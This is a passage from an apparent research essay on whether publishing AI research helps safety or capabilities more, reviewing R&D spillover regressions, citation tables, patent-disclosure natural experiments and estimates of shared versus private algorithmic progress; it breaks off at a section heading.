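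Firms in one technical area might all spend more on research when demand for their products rises, which could look like a spillover in the regression. Bloom and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects using changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. Both market-value effects kept the same direction but nearly tripled in size, which suggests that the direction is more certain than the amount. Bloom and colleagues concluded that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms. They estimated the return on additional research at 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm.

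This regression would be hard to run on frontier AI developers. There are few of them, and they use similar methods to sell similar products, so the two pools would rise and fall together. The regression also counts all research spending, whether or not the firm publishes the results. A company gets the same kind of benefit from hiring a rival's engineers as from reading the rival's papers, but only the second depends on publication.

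The closeness measure has another drawback for comparing safety with capabilities. If researchers sorted AI papers into only those two classes, a company that published only capability research and an institute that published only safety research would have a closeness of zero, even if they read each other's work every day. Bloom and colleagues offer an alternative, the Mahalanobis measure, which treats two classes as related if the same firms often work in both. Counting the references between safety and capability papers is a more direct way to trace knowledge flows.

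### A citation table for capability and safety research

To measure citations between capability and safety research, researchers first classify a set of AI papers as one or the other according to their main result. They should do this without looking at the reference lists, because classifying a paper as safety research for citing safety papers would inflate the number of citations within that field. Then they count the references from each field to the other and compare the counts with those expected from the sizes of the two fields.

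Suppose that safety papers make up 5 percent of the papers that researchers could cite, and capability papers the other 95 percent. The table gives invented numbers of references, with the ratio of actual to expected references in brackets.

| Citing papers | References to capability papers | References to safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 196,000 (1.03) | 4,000 (0.4) | 200,000 |
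| Safety | 6,000 (0.63) | 4,000 (8) | 10,000 |

In capability papers, 2 percent of references are to safety papers. If capability papers cited the two fields in proportion to size, the share would be 5 percent, so the ratio of actual to expected share is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. In safety papers, 60 percent of references are to capability papers, compared with an expected 95 percent, so the ratio is 60 ÷ 95 = 0.63.

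The raw counts would mislead in two ways. Safety papers receive 4,000 references from each field, but this doesn't mean they are equally useful to both, because capability papers contain 20 times as many references in total. Relative to expectation, safety papers cite safety research 20 times as heavily as capability papers do (8 against 0.4). The 60 percent figure also makes safety research look heavily dependent on capability research, which it uses a lot, but less than the size of the capability field would predict. In this example, both fields cite each other less than expected, and the shortfall is larger in capability papers' citations of safety papers.

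The flow can be important even when the ratio is low, because those 4,000 references could include a few safety methods that made every later model more useful. Citations of safety papers are also concentrated on the work of a few companies, so one famous paper can shift the ratio.

The ratio depends on which papers are used to calculate the expected share and on how safety is defined. Safety is a young field, and researchers mostly cite recent work. If safety papers are 5 percent of all papers but 8 percent of those from the past three years, the expected share should be closer to 8 percent. Using 8 percent lowers the ratio for capability papers from 0.4 to 0.25. Now suppose a definition as broad as Strauss and colleagues' keyword search raised safety's share of all papers to 20 percent and its share of capability papers' references to 15 percent, by including tests and benchmarks that capability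 researchers already cite. The ratio would then be 0.75 with no change in what anyone cited.

### What citations have shown about AI

The best evidence on capabilities comes from tracing finished models back to the research behind them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Barnett read the developers' reports on these models and three of their predecessors, and traced each technique to the paper that introduced it. The list includes the Transformer and FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main calculations. The catalogue is better evidence of use than a list of highly cited papers because it includes only techniques that were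 part of a model or the acknowledged inspiration for part of one.

DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and the other 12, or 71 percent, came from outside. Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work, so the true outside share may well be higher. Three uncited outside techniques, for example, would raise it to 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. But the catalogue counts every innovation equally, and DeepSeek's five could have contributed more to the model than the other 12 together. It also leaves out later stages of training and the earlier research that each innovation built on.

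About half of the innovations in the catalogue could have been developed by a group limited to eight H100s, a type of AI chip that many companies have used to train large models. Nine of the 36 needed hardware for testing but very little computation. Smaller groups could therefore still have produced useful ideas if a frontier developer had stopped publishing. That supply of ideas may be shrinking, since the computation behind the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. These figures also understate the computation that research requires, because they exclude failed experiments and much of the testing to check that a method still works in larger models.

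Other citation studies track the use of AI research in other sciences. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) studied papers outside computer science from institutions with a sustained record in AI. Papers that cited AI research generally received more citations. The proportional gain was largest at institutions with moderate AI expertise, perhaps because their researchers understood the methods but still wrote for people in their own field. This fits the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, but citations measure attention, and the gain may partly reflect ambitious researchers being more likely to try AI methods.

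Tan and colleagues also found that papers from the leading AI institutions more often became "substitute citation gateways", which later researchers cited instead of the AI research those papers drew on. A count of direct citations therefore credits the intermediary. If a safety paper introduces a technique and a well-known capability paper adopts it, hundreds of later developers may use the technique and cite only the capability paper. The two-by-two table would record one citation from capability research to safety research and hundreds within capability research.

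### References without learning, and learning without references

Some references don't reflect any transfer of knowledge. Researchers may cite a colleague or a likely reviewer out of courtesy, or add a well-known paper to show that they know the field. Self-citations often describe a paper's origins accurately, but they don't show knowledge moving between organisations. When safety teams cite their own earlier papers, they also make safety research look more closed in the table than it is. Suppose that 1,500 of the 4,000 references from safety papers to safety papers were self-citations, and that none of the references to capability papers were. Without them, capability papers would receive 6,000 of the remaining 8,500 references, or 71 percent, and the ratio would rise from 0.63 to 0.74.

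Courtesy citations are harder to remove, because a researcher has to read the sentence around each one. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (Li and Bu, 2026) examines this context in AI-related biomedical papers that cite patents, the reverse of the direction Marx and Fuegi studied. Only 746 of 189,073 papers (0.4 percent) had a reference labelled as a patent. Three language models classified 1,544 mentions by purpose, place in the paper and attitude to the patent. Mentions that gave background were mostly neutral and came in introductions. Mentions of patented technology that the researchers had adopted were more likely to be favourable and to appear in the methods section.

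Li and Bu conclude that these citations are selective signals, not direct measures of knowledge transfer. Their percentages may not apply to AI papers that cite each other, but their method could. A researcher could make the two-by-two table twice, once with all references and once with only those whose wording shows that the citing paper used the cited work. If capability papers mentioned safety research mainly in their introductions, the second table would show a much smaller flow.

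The more serious problem for AI is that developers can learn from published research without citing it. A developer that doesn't describe how it trained its model leaves no references to trace, however many published methods it used. Barnett could study Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described their training in detail, and the catalogue excludes the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

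Because citations miss unpublished work, they probably make openness look better for safety than it is. Suppose 100 safety projects and 100 capability projects use a published method, but 80 of the safety projects publish their results and only 20 of the capability projects do. The method would appear to be used four times as much in safety research, although actual use is equal. This bias should grow as developers become more secretive about capabilities, though it could reverse for a method that companies use mainly in unpublished safety tests.

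### Comparing texts instead of references

The main alternative to using citations is to measure how similar texts are. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) uses this method for a period without citation data. It covers about 300,000 titles and patent descriptions from England between 1600 and 1800, when a book's title often served as a short abstract. A language model trained on historical text turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Koschnick then compared the past and future of different fields to estimate how much each drew on the others. In the early 1600s, scientific works that drew more on technology, and technological works that drew more on science, were no more innovative than the rest and may have been less so. From about 1740, they were more innovative.

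Similar wording can come from a change in fashion, so Koschnick repeated the analysis for 14 fields that should have had no effect, including poetry and drama, and found no such pattern. The main results held when a language model rewrote every title in a simpler style. Like matched controls, these tests show how much similarity to expect without a flow of knowledge. The measures also agreed with citations of historical patents.

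For AI research, text similarity could detect a method that a paper describes without citing its source, and it would ignore courtesy citations of unrelated papers. It could also cover documents with few references, such as system cards. However, two groups may describe similar methods because both learned from a third or because each discovered the method independently. Independent discovery is common enough in a fast-moving field to make this a serious weakness. Comparing dates only partly solves the problem, since the group that published second may have started first. Text similarity also can't detect what a closed developer has learned from others unless the developer describes its methods somewhere.

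## What changes in disclosure rules did in other fields

Most citation studies cannot show what later researchers would have done without a published result. Comparing published results with secret ones doesn't solve this problem, because companies choose which to publish. If they publish most in fields that are already growing, published results will attract more follow-on research even if publication itself has no effect.

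A change in the rules avoids much of this problem because it alters disclosure for thousands of results at once, whatever their merits. If the change doesn't apply to some similar results, researchers can use those for comparison. Economists call this a natural experiment. The best-studied examples come from patents and biology, and include both rules that sped up disclosure and orders that forbade it.

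### Comparing American patents with their European twins

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999. Before the Act took effect, the US Patent Office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average, and it never published applications that failed. For applications filed from 29 November 2000 onwards, the Act required the Office to publish after 18 months unless the applicant gave up foreign protection. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle the flow of inventions.

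Inventors who want protection abroad file applications for the same invention in several countries. The European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since it opened in 1977, so the Act did not change when it published them. Hegde and colleagues therefore matched 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with their European "twins" (applications for the same inventions).

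They analysed the pairs using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. The table shows the arithmetic with invented figures for the average number of citations per patent.

| | Filed before the Act | Filed after the Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| European twins | 6 | 7 | +1 |

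US patents gained three citations after the Act. Their European twins gained one without any change in the rules, perhaps because inventors everywhere had started citing more. Subtracting the European gain leaves an effect of 3 − 1 = 2 citations. The higher starting count for US patents doesn't affect this result, because the method compares changes in citations.

With real data, economists estimate the same quantity in a regression:

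Outcome = a + b × US + c × (US × After) + controls + family effect + month effect + error

US equals 1 for the American member of a pair and 0 for the European one, and After equals 1 for applications filed once the Act was in force. The effect of the Act is c. The family effect removes everything the two members of a pair share, including the quality of the invention, and the month effect removes booms and slumps that affect both continents.

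All this assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the Act, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe whether that is true, but researchers can look for signs that it is false. Hegde and colleagues found that citations to the twins had moved together before the Act. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the Act had begun in July 1999. They also found no extra citations for US patents granted within 18 months, which the Act could not have made public any sooner.

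### How much follow-on research earlier disclosure produced

After the Act, US patents received 14.7 percent more citations in the ten years following disclosure, relative to their European twins. The gain was 5.7 percent over five years, but over three years there was a loss. The early loss probably comes from when Hegde and colleagues started counting. For patents before the Act, they started on the day of the grant, when a patent draws attention and its legal scope becomes final. For patents after the Act, they started while the application was still pending. A researcher who looked only at the first three years would have concluded that early disclosure discouraged follow-on research.

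The average wait for a patent's first citations fell by 25 to 29 percent. Part of the drop was automatic, because the wait is counted from the application date and the Act made applications visible about two years sooner (about a year and a half in the journal version, Hegde and colleagues 2023). The figure therefore shows how much sooner follow-on work appeared, but it doesn't show that inventors reacted faster to what they read.

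Companies already know about their own inventions, so earlier publication should not make them cite themselves more. Hegde and colleagues found no consistent rise in self-citations, which makes it more likely that the extra citations reflect learning between companies. Citations to the European twins did not fall, so inventors had not simply switched from citing one twin to the other.

These estimates are probably too low, because an American engineer could already read the European twin at 18 months. The comparison measures only what a second publication in the United States added. The effect was larger where the foreign version was harder to use. In one comparison, the wait for a first citation fell by 20 percent for US patents with European twins but by 37 percent for those with Japanese twins, which appear in Japanese. Applications filed through an international system that publishes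 everything in one place showed very little effect.

Supporters of the Act had also hoped that it would reduce duplicated research. Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent overlapped with patents in the same technical subclass that other organisations filed 19 to 36 months later. Overlap fell by about 2 percent among the closest matches and rose by 12 percent in the middle of the range. They interpret this as a sign that inventors avoided repeating others' work and borrowed more from related work. The evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because the fall disappears when they compare the patents' texts instead of their official categories. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they cite separate evidence that examiners rejected fewer applications for overlapping with earlier patents after the Act.

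The Nobel laureates had objected that a firm forced to reveal its work early might do less of it. Hegde and colleagues tested this by comparing listed firms in technologies where patents had been slow to be granted, which the Act exposed most, with firms in technologies where patents were granted faster. Each additional standard deviation of exposure, or about 16 months of earlier publication, was associated with 4 percent more research spending. They calculate that a research tax credit would have to rise by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points to produce the same increase.

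This result deserves less confidence than the one on citations, because firms have no twins to compare them with. The slow technologies included digital communications, where patents took about 48 months to be granted, and the dot-com boom and bust in that industry during the same years could also have affected spending. The most and least exposed firms had similar spending trends before the Act, however. The Act also gave inventors a right to collect royalties from anyone who used a published invention before the patent was granted, which may have protected their incentive to invest. The 4 percent therefore reflects the combined effect of earlier disclosure and the right to royalties.

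### Whether newcomers gained most

An increase in follow-on research could come from outsiders who had no other access to the knowledge, or from insiders who now got it sooner. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, examined this by comparing patents filed just before and just after the same Act came into force. They found that disclosure one year earlier raised citations by 12 percent, but the new citations came from much the same places as before and from technologies slightly closer to that of the cited patent. Citations from patents handled by specialist patent-attorney firms, which are good at searching the patent literature, grew twice as much as other citations. They conclude that the gains went to people who were already watching the area and could understand what they read.

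This is compatible with the growing overlap among less similar patents, because Hegde and colleagues looked for overlap only within a technical subclass, where even the less similar patents were fairly close. Both results suggest that earlier disclosure spreads knowledge within a field more than between fields. Hegde and colleagues also found that the Act had a larger effect on citations to patents by foreign inventors, whose ideas American engineers were less likely to hear about at a local meeting or conference.

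Patent libraries offer a better test of what happens when people who had little access to patents gain it. Before the internet, these libraries were the only places outside the Patent Office's headquarters where the public could read and properly search the full collection. In 1975 the office began adding libraries, aiming for at least one in every state. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with those around 267 similar libraries, usually in the same state, that held other government documents. In the five years after a patent library opened, people within 15 miles of it produced about 18 percent more patents. Other comparison groups gave figures between 8 and 20 percent.

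Little of the libraries' apparent effect is likely to come from librarians applying to join the programme because they saw a local boom coming. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, got their libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians recalled being attracted by the annual training trip to Washington. Patenting had also followed similar paths in both groups of areas before the libraries opened. It is still unclear whether the libraries led people to invent more or only to patent more of what they invented.

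Whether newcomers gained more than others depends on how newcomers are defined. Firms that had filed their first patent less than three years before the library opened, or had none yet, increased their patenting by 23 percent, against about 16 percent for older firms. When Furman and colleagues used places still waiting for a patent library as the comparison, only young and small firms showed a clear gain. But new teams of inventors gained 25 percent, about the same as experienced inventors and teams (22 percent). People patenting alone for the first time gained only about 7 percent, which could be chance.

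More than half of the increase in patents came from those containing words that were new to the area but that inventors elsewhere had already used. Patents with words new to the whole country showed no clear increase, although they are so rare that the estimate cannot rule out an increase of about a third. The libraries therefore seem to have helped areas catch up with technology known elsewhere rather than develop technology new to the country.

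Established companies can benefit from the same kind of access. By 1980 the drug company Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds in search of a better antibiotic and was about to give up. Its chemists then came across a patent from Pliva, a Yugoslav firm, while reading documents at the Patent Office. They modified Pliva's molecule and applied for their own patent six months after Pliva's was published. Pfizer later took out a licence from Pliva and sold the drug as Zithromax, whose annual sales peaked at $2 billion.

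The clearest evidence about newcomers comes from a study of laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for genetic research, called Cre-lox and Onco, and heavily restricted academics' use of them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the NIH under which academic researchers got a free, simple licence and a non-profit laboratory would supply the mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. Most of the rest were "knock-out" mice, which were also patented, but the university that held the patent did not enforce it.

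Annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30 percent relative to the others. The gain grew from 22 percent in the first few years to 43 percent later. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47 percent), which had been harder to get, than for Onco mice (27 percent). Most of the new citations came from researchers who had not cited that mouse before, and they covered a wider range of topics. Murray and colleagues (2016) report in the published article that scientists did not create fewer new mice as a result. Such a decline had been the main worry about weakening the patent holder's control.

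A "new" researcher in this study could be a senior professor who had never used that particular mouse, so the result does not show that openness brought beginners into science. The Cre-lox figure is also based on only 28 papers. The NIH might have pushed for an agreement because demand for these mice was already rising, but Murray and colleagues found that, before the agreement, citations to the affected papers had followed much the same trend as citations to papers on knock-out mice.

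The papers describing these mice were public all along, but the cost of getting and using the animals changed. This change had about twice as large an effect on citations as the earlier publication of patents. The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different fields and kinds of document, but it suggests that access to a working tool can matter more than access to its description.

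### What imposed secrecy cost

Governments have also forced inventors to keep their inventions secret. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, covering technologies such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors who disclosed their work faced up to two years in prison and had no right of appeal. The government lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945.

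Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same class and year. To separate the effect of secrecy from this selection, Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the fact that the secrecy orders ended on the same day. Secrecy delayed applications from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed those from 1945. If secrecy reduces follow-on invention, secret patents from early in the war should have done worse, relative to ordinary patents of the same age, than secret patents from the end.

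Among firms that were not doing research for the war effort, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the same difference among ordinary patents. They received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left alone did not show this pattern, which suggests that the secrecy orders caused it. The loss of citations was concentrated among inventions filed three to four years after the secret one and faded later. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on work, not permanent forgetting. Secrecy mainly affected whether an invention received one or two citations and had no detectable effect on whether it received many, so the most influential inventions may have led to follow-on work anyway.

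The orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms with a high share of secret patent applications in a technology were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without a government research contract reacted most. Large firms were less affected, and Gross suggests some may have benefited because secrecy also held back rivals that might have overtaken them.

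These results are hard to interpret because secrecy orders not only hid information but also withheld the patent and often kept the product off the market. Terms from secret chemical patents were almost entirely absent from DuPont's catalogues of 1944 and 1946, while about 10 percent of comparable terms from other patents appeared there. A firm may have left a field because it could not sell anything, and outsiders may have built less on an invention because they could not buy it. Some firms may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this is not the main explanation, because if it were, large firms would have reacted more than small ones.

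The orders seem to have achieved their purpose. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents through the full text of other patents and through millions of scanned books. Until 1945 these words were no more common than new words from other patents, but then their use jumped and stayed high. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view, but it can't show what foreign intelligence services had learned.

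Secrecy also tended to outlast its justification. Officials could lift an order if they decided that the enemy already had similar technology, meaning that the rediscovery lag was over. They seldom did so before the end of the war. Any one of the four reviewing agencies could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it early, and officials preferred to be cautious.

There is less evidence from peacetime. Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri studied American secrecy orders from 1982 to 2002. Furman and colleagues, summarising a 2019 draft, report that older patents cited by the secret applications received fewer citations from others while the orders were in force. This is consistent with the idea that hiding an invention also hides the line of research it belongs to. But the patent office now rarely issues these orders. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171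 on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 25 during the war. The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate because such unusual inventions are difficult to match with ordinary ones, and because the orders also withhold patent rights.

Scientific papers carry no such rights, so a barrier between scientists would better isolate the effect of information. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) studied such a barrier, the collapse of international scientific exchange around the First World War. Gross cites their work as evidence that access to the latest knowledge can be a key input to technological progress. A world war also takes scientists from their laboratories and cuts their funding, so any study of this period has to separate those effects from the effect of losing foreign journals.

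### Which results carry over to AI

The effect on research spending is the hardest to apply to AI. A patent owner can publish an invention and still stop others from copying it, or charge them for a licence, as Pliva did. An AI developer that describes a training method in a paper usually gives up most of its control, because rivals can use the method in private without outsiders knowing. Firms that had to publish patents sooner spent 4 percent more on research, but they might well have spent less if publication had meant losing exclusivity. The effect on follow-on research could be larger in AI, because people seldom need permission to build on a published result.

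AI also moves much faster. The 1999 Act cut a wait of three and a half years to 18 months, whereas AI researchers often post a preprint within weeks of finishing their work. If the estimate of 12 percent per year applied to AI, a six-month hold like the one Google DeepMind introduced for some of its research would reduce citations by about 6 percent. But six months is a small part of a patent's useful life and may be most of an AI method's. Hegde and colleagues found that earlier disclosure raised research spending most in industries with short technology cycles, which suggests that each month of delay matters more in a fast-moving field. However, people in such a field also rediscover things sooner, which limits how much any publication can speed them up.

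Readers can do more with a publication when it is more complete. Patent libraries had the strongest effect in chemistry, where a patent shows the exact molecule. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours in chemistry but only three in electrical engineering. A paper with code and full training details is like a chemical patent. Rivals probably learn much less from a technical report that leaves out the model's size, data and training method, though both count as publications.

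Using published AI research also takes computing power. A chemist can often make a published molecule in an ordinary laboratory, but only a few companies can try out a new method on a frontier model. Papers about training at that scale may therefore help established companies more than patents did. This limit applies less to smaller-scale research, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight chips to develop. Releasing a model's weights, as Meta did with its LLaMA language model, is more like the NIH agreements on mice than a change in patent law, because it gives people a working tool that they could not afford to make.

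The wartime government could bind every patent applicant in the country to secrecy and threaten them with prison, while an AI company can bind only its own staff and partners, and a rival may publish the same result next week. The success of the wartime orders is therefore closer to a best case than to what one developer should expect from voluntary secrecy. The drawbacks may also be smaller, since a company that chooses secrecy can still sell its product. Gross's results for wartime research contractors are more encouraging for developers who want to share results with a selected group. Contractors could get permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of citations to their patents. However, they also had government money and a guaranteed customer, so the sharing may not be the reason.

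The Act's effect on citations was somewhat larger in fields where more applicants had opted out of early publication, presumably because they valued secrecy more. If AI is similar, publishing the results that developers now withhold would have a larger effect than publishing the ones they already release.

None of these studies separates useful follow-on work from harmful follow-on work. A patent on a better explosive and a patent on a way to detect explosives each add one citation. Even Gross, who studied inventions that officials considered dangerous, treats lost follow-on work as a drawback, although some of it may have been what the orders were meant to prevent. A 14.7 percent increase in all follow-on research is compatible with a positive or a negative D, the differential effect of publication on safety and capabilities. Research on software vulnerabilities addresses this problem more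 directly, since the same disclosure helps both those who repair a flaw and those who exploit it.

Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of the NIH agreements separately for citations from new and existing users of each mouse, then tested whether the two effects differed. A researcher could do the same with safety and capability papers that build on an AI result. Finding an unaffected group for comparison would be harder. The Patent Office handles hundreds of thousands of applications a year, but there are only a few frontier AI developers, and they all read the same papers. If a disclosure helped them all equally, comparing them would not reveal its effect, however large.

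## How much frontier progress rested on shared knowledge

Another way to estimate what publication contributed is to divide the growth in AI capabilities among its causes. These are usually computing power, shared progress (efficiency gains that reach all developers at about the same time) and private progress (gains that stay with the developer that made them). Published research is open to everyone, so most of its effect should appear as shared progress.

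Researchers express all three in units of computing power. A new method that lets a developer train an equally good model with half the computation doubles the developer's "effective compute".

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this division for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated the equation

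ln(yᵢ ÷ (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ cᵢ + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is model i's score, corrected for lucky guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that score, which can keep rising steadily as the score levels off near 100 percent. Training compute, cᵢ, is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The term δₜ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures shared progress. The term νⱼ captures developer j's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term εᵢ includes anything particular to one model.

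The estimate of β was 0.789, so ten times as much computing power would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in computing power. The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, was 0.692 higher than for the first, which ended in September 2023. Since 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) = 7.5, shared progress let developers reach the same score with less than a seventh of the computation. By the same calculation, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much.

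The balance between the causes is very different at the frontier than below it. The table compares two pairs of models. Contributions are in log-odds and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
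| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which was more than enough to explain the improvement. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which explains the negative entry. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to computing power. In the other pair, the score rose slightly even though computing power fell 50-fold, with shared and private progress contributing about equally. Better techniques therefore did much more to reduce the computing power needed for modest abilities than to extend the best ones.

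### How firm the split is

The size of the shared part depends on which models are in the sample. Among the 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply only a 2.2-fold gain, which could be due to chance. Among the half of those models with the most training compute, they imply a gain of about 51-fold. In the full sample, the regression puts all the shared progress before the middle of the period. Few people in the field would believe that shared progress stopped in early 2024, so 7.5 is best read as a rough average.

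The estimates of private progress are weakest for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's coefficient implies that it is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could be below one or in the hundreds. Closed developers also don't reveal their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates them. Without those models, the frontier comparison ends at DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.5. Computing power then contributes 1.5 and shared progress still contributes 0.7, so the contribution of shared progress rises from a quarter of that of computing power to nearly half.

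Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their data did not include the computation these models use while answering. When they added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest cause. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Leaving out reasoning models can hide gains made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on capabilities, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model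 for good answers. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore describes a period that was already ending when the data stopped.

### Tracing the gains to particular methods

A regression can measure shared progress without identifying the ideas behind it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those ideas. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods had made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

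Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and dominated language modelling before the Transformer. When they combined the changes in one model, the improvement was only 7.9-fold.

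The rest of the 22,000-fold gain seems to have come from scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more computation. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and got a 352-fold advantage. Another 3.7-fold gain came from dividing computation better between model size and the amount of training text. OpenAI researchers had published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training text equally. The remaining changes added a 2.6-fold gain.

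Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculated each method's share from logarithms. The combined gain is about 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or roughly 3,360. The Transformer's share is ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360, or 72 percent. The Chinchilla rebalancing accounts for 16 percent and everything else for 12 percent.

These shares are extrapolated from experiments whose largest model had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. The two main innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM curves by 25 percent either way. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had been following OpenAI's rule, which is uncertain for many models. If they had, publishing the Chinchilla paper helped partly by correcting a mistake that an earlier publication had spread.

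The experiments also affect how to interpret the regression. Computing power explains most of frontier progress after 2022, but practically everyone was using Transformers by then, and the same chips would have produced far less progress with LSTMs. A published idea can therefore be essential to frontier progress yet explain almost none of it in a regression that starts after everyone has adopted the idea.

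They also complicate Bostrom's expectation that shared methods help followers most. A developer with a small budget might have gained by a factor of ten from a decade of published methods, while a frontier developer gained by a factor of thousands.

### Why all the identified gains came from published work

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing both came from published papers, but this does not show that publication produced nearly all the progress in efficiency up to 2023, because Gundlach and colleagues could test only methods they knew about. If a company had been using a secret method that improved efficiency tenfold, that method would not have been among the components they replaced. They acknowledge that they did not test less widely known innovations.

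Their reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Measured against the full estimate, the Transformer's share drops from 72 to 59 percent, and 19 percent has no identified source. Secret methods could account for some of that 19 percent, as could better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or an error in the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, which would eliminate the shortfall. The estimate is based on models described in the research literature, so a method that never left one company might be missing from both the estimate and the reconstruction.

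Large private gains are most likely in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They used only public material, so these gains were available to anyone. But if the choice of data matters this much, companies' secrecy about training data conceals one of the main sources of efficiency. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, so the private gain at the frontier may be smaller than the small-model results suggest.

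Comparing an insider's estimate of efficiency gains with one based on open models gives a crude check on how much progress was shared. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and a separate estimate of about threefold for open models. If the first figure included private methods and the second did not, shared progress would make up ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or 79 percent, of the total. This calculation is probably too simple, because the threefold figure comes from the falling price of using models, not the cost of training them, and an open model can contain many methods that its developer never described.

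### Why the shared share is neither a ceiling nor a floor

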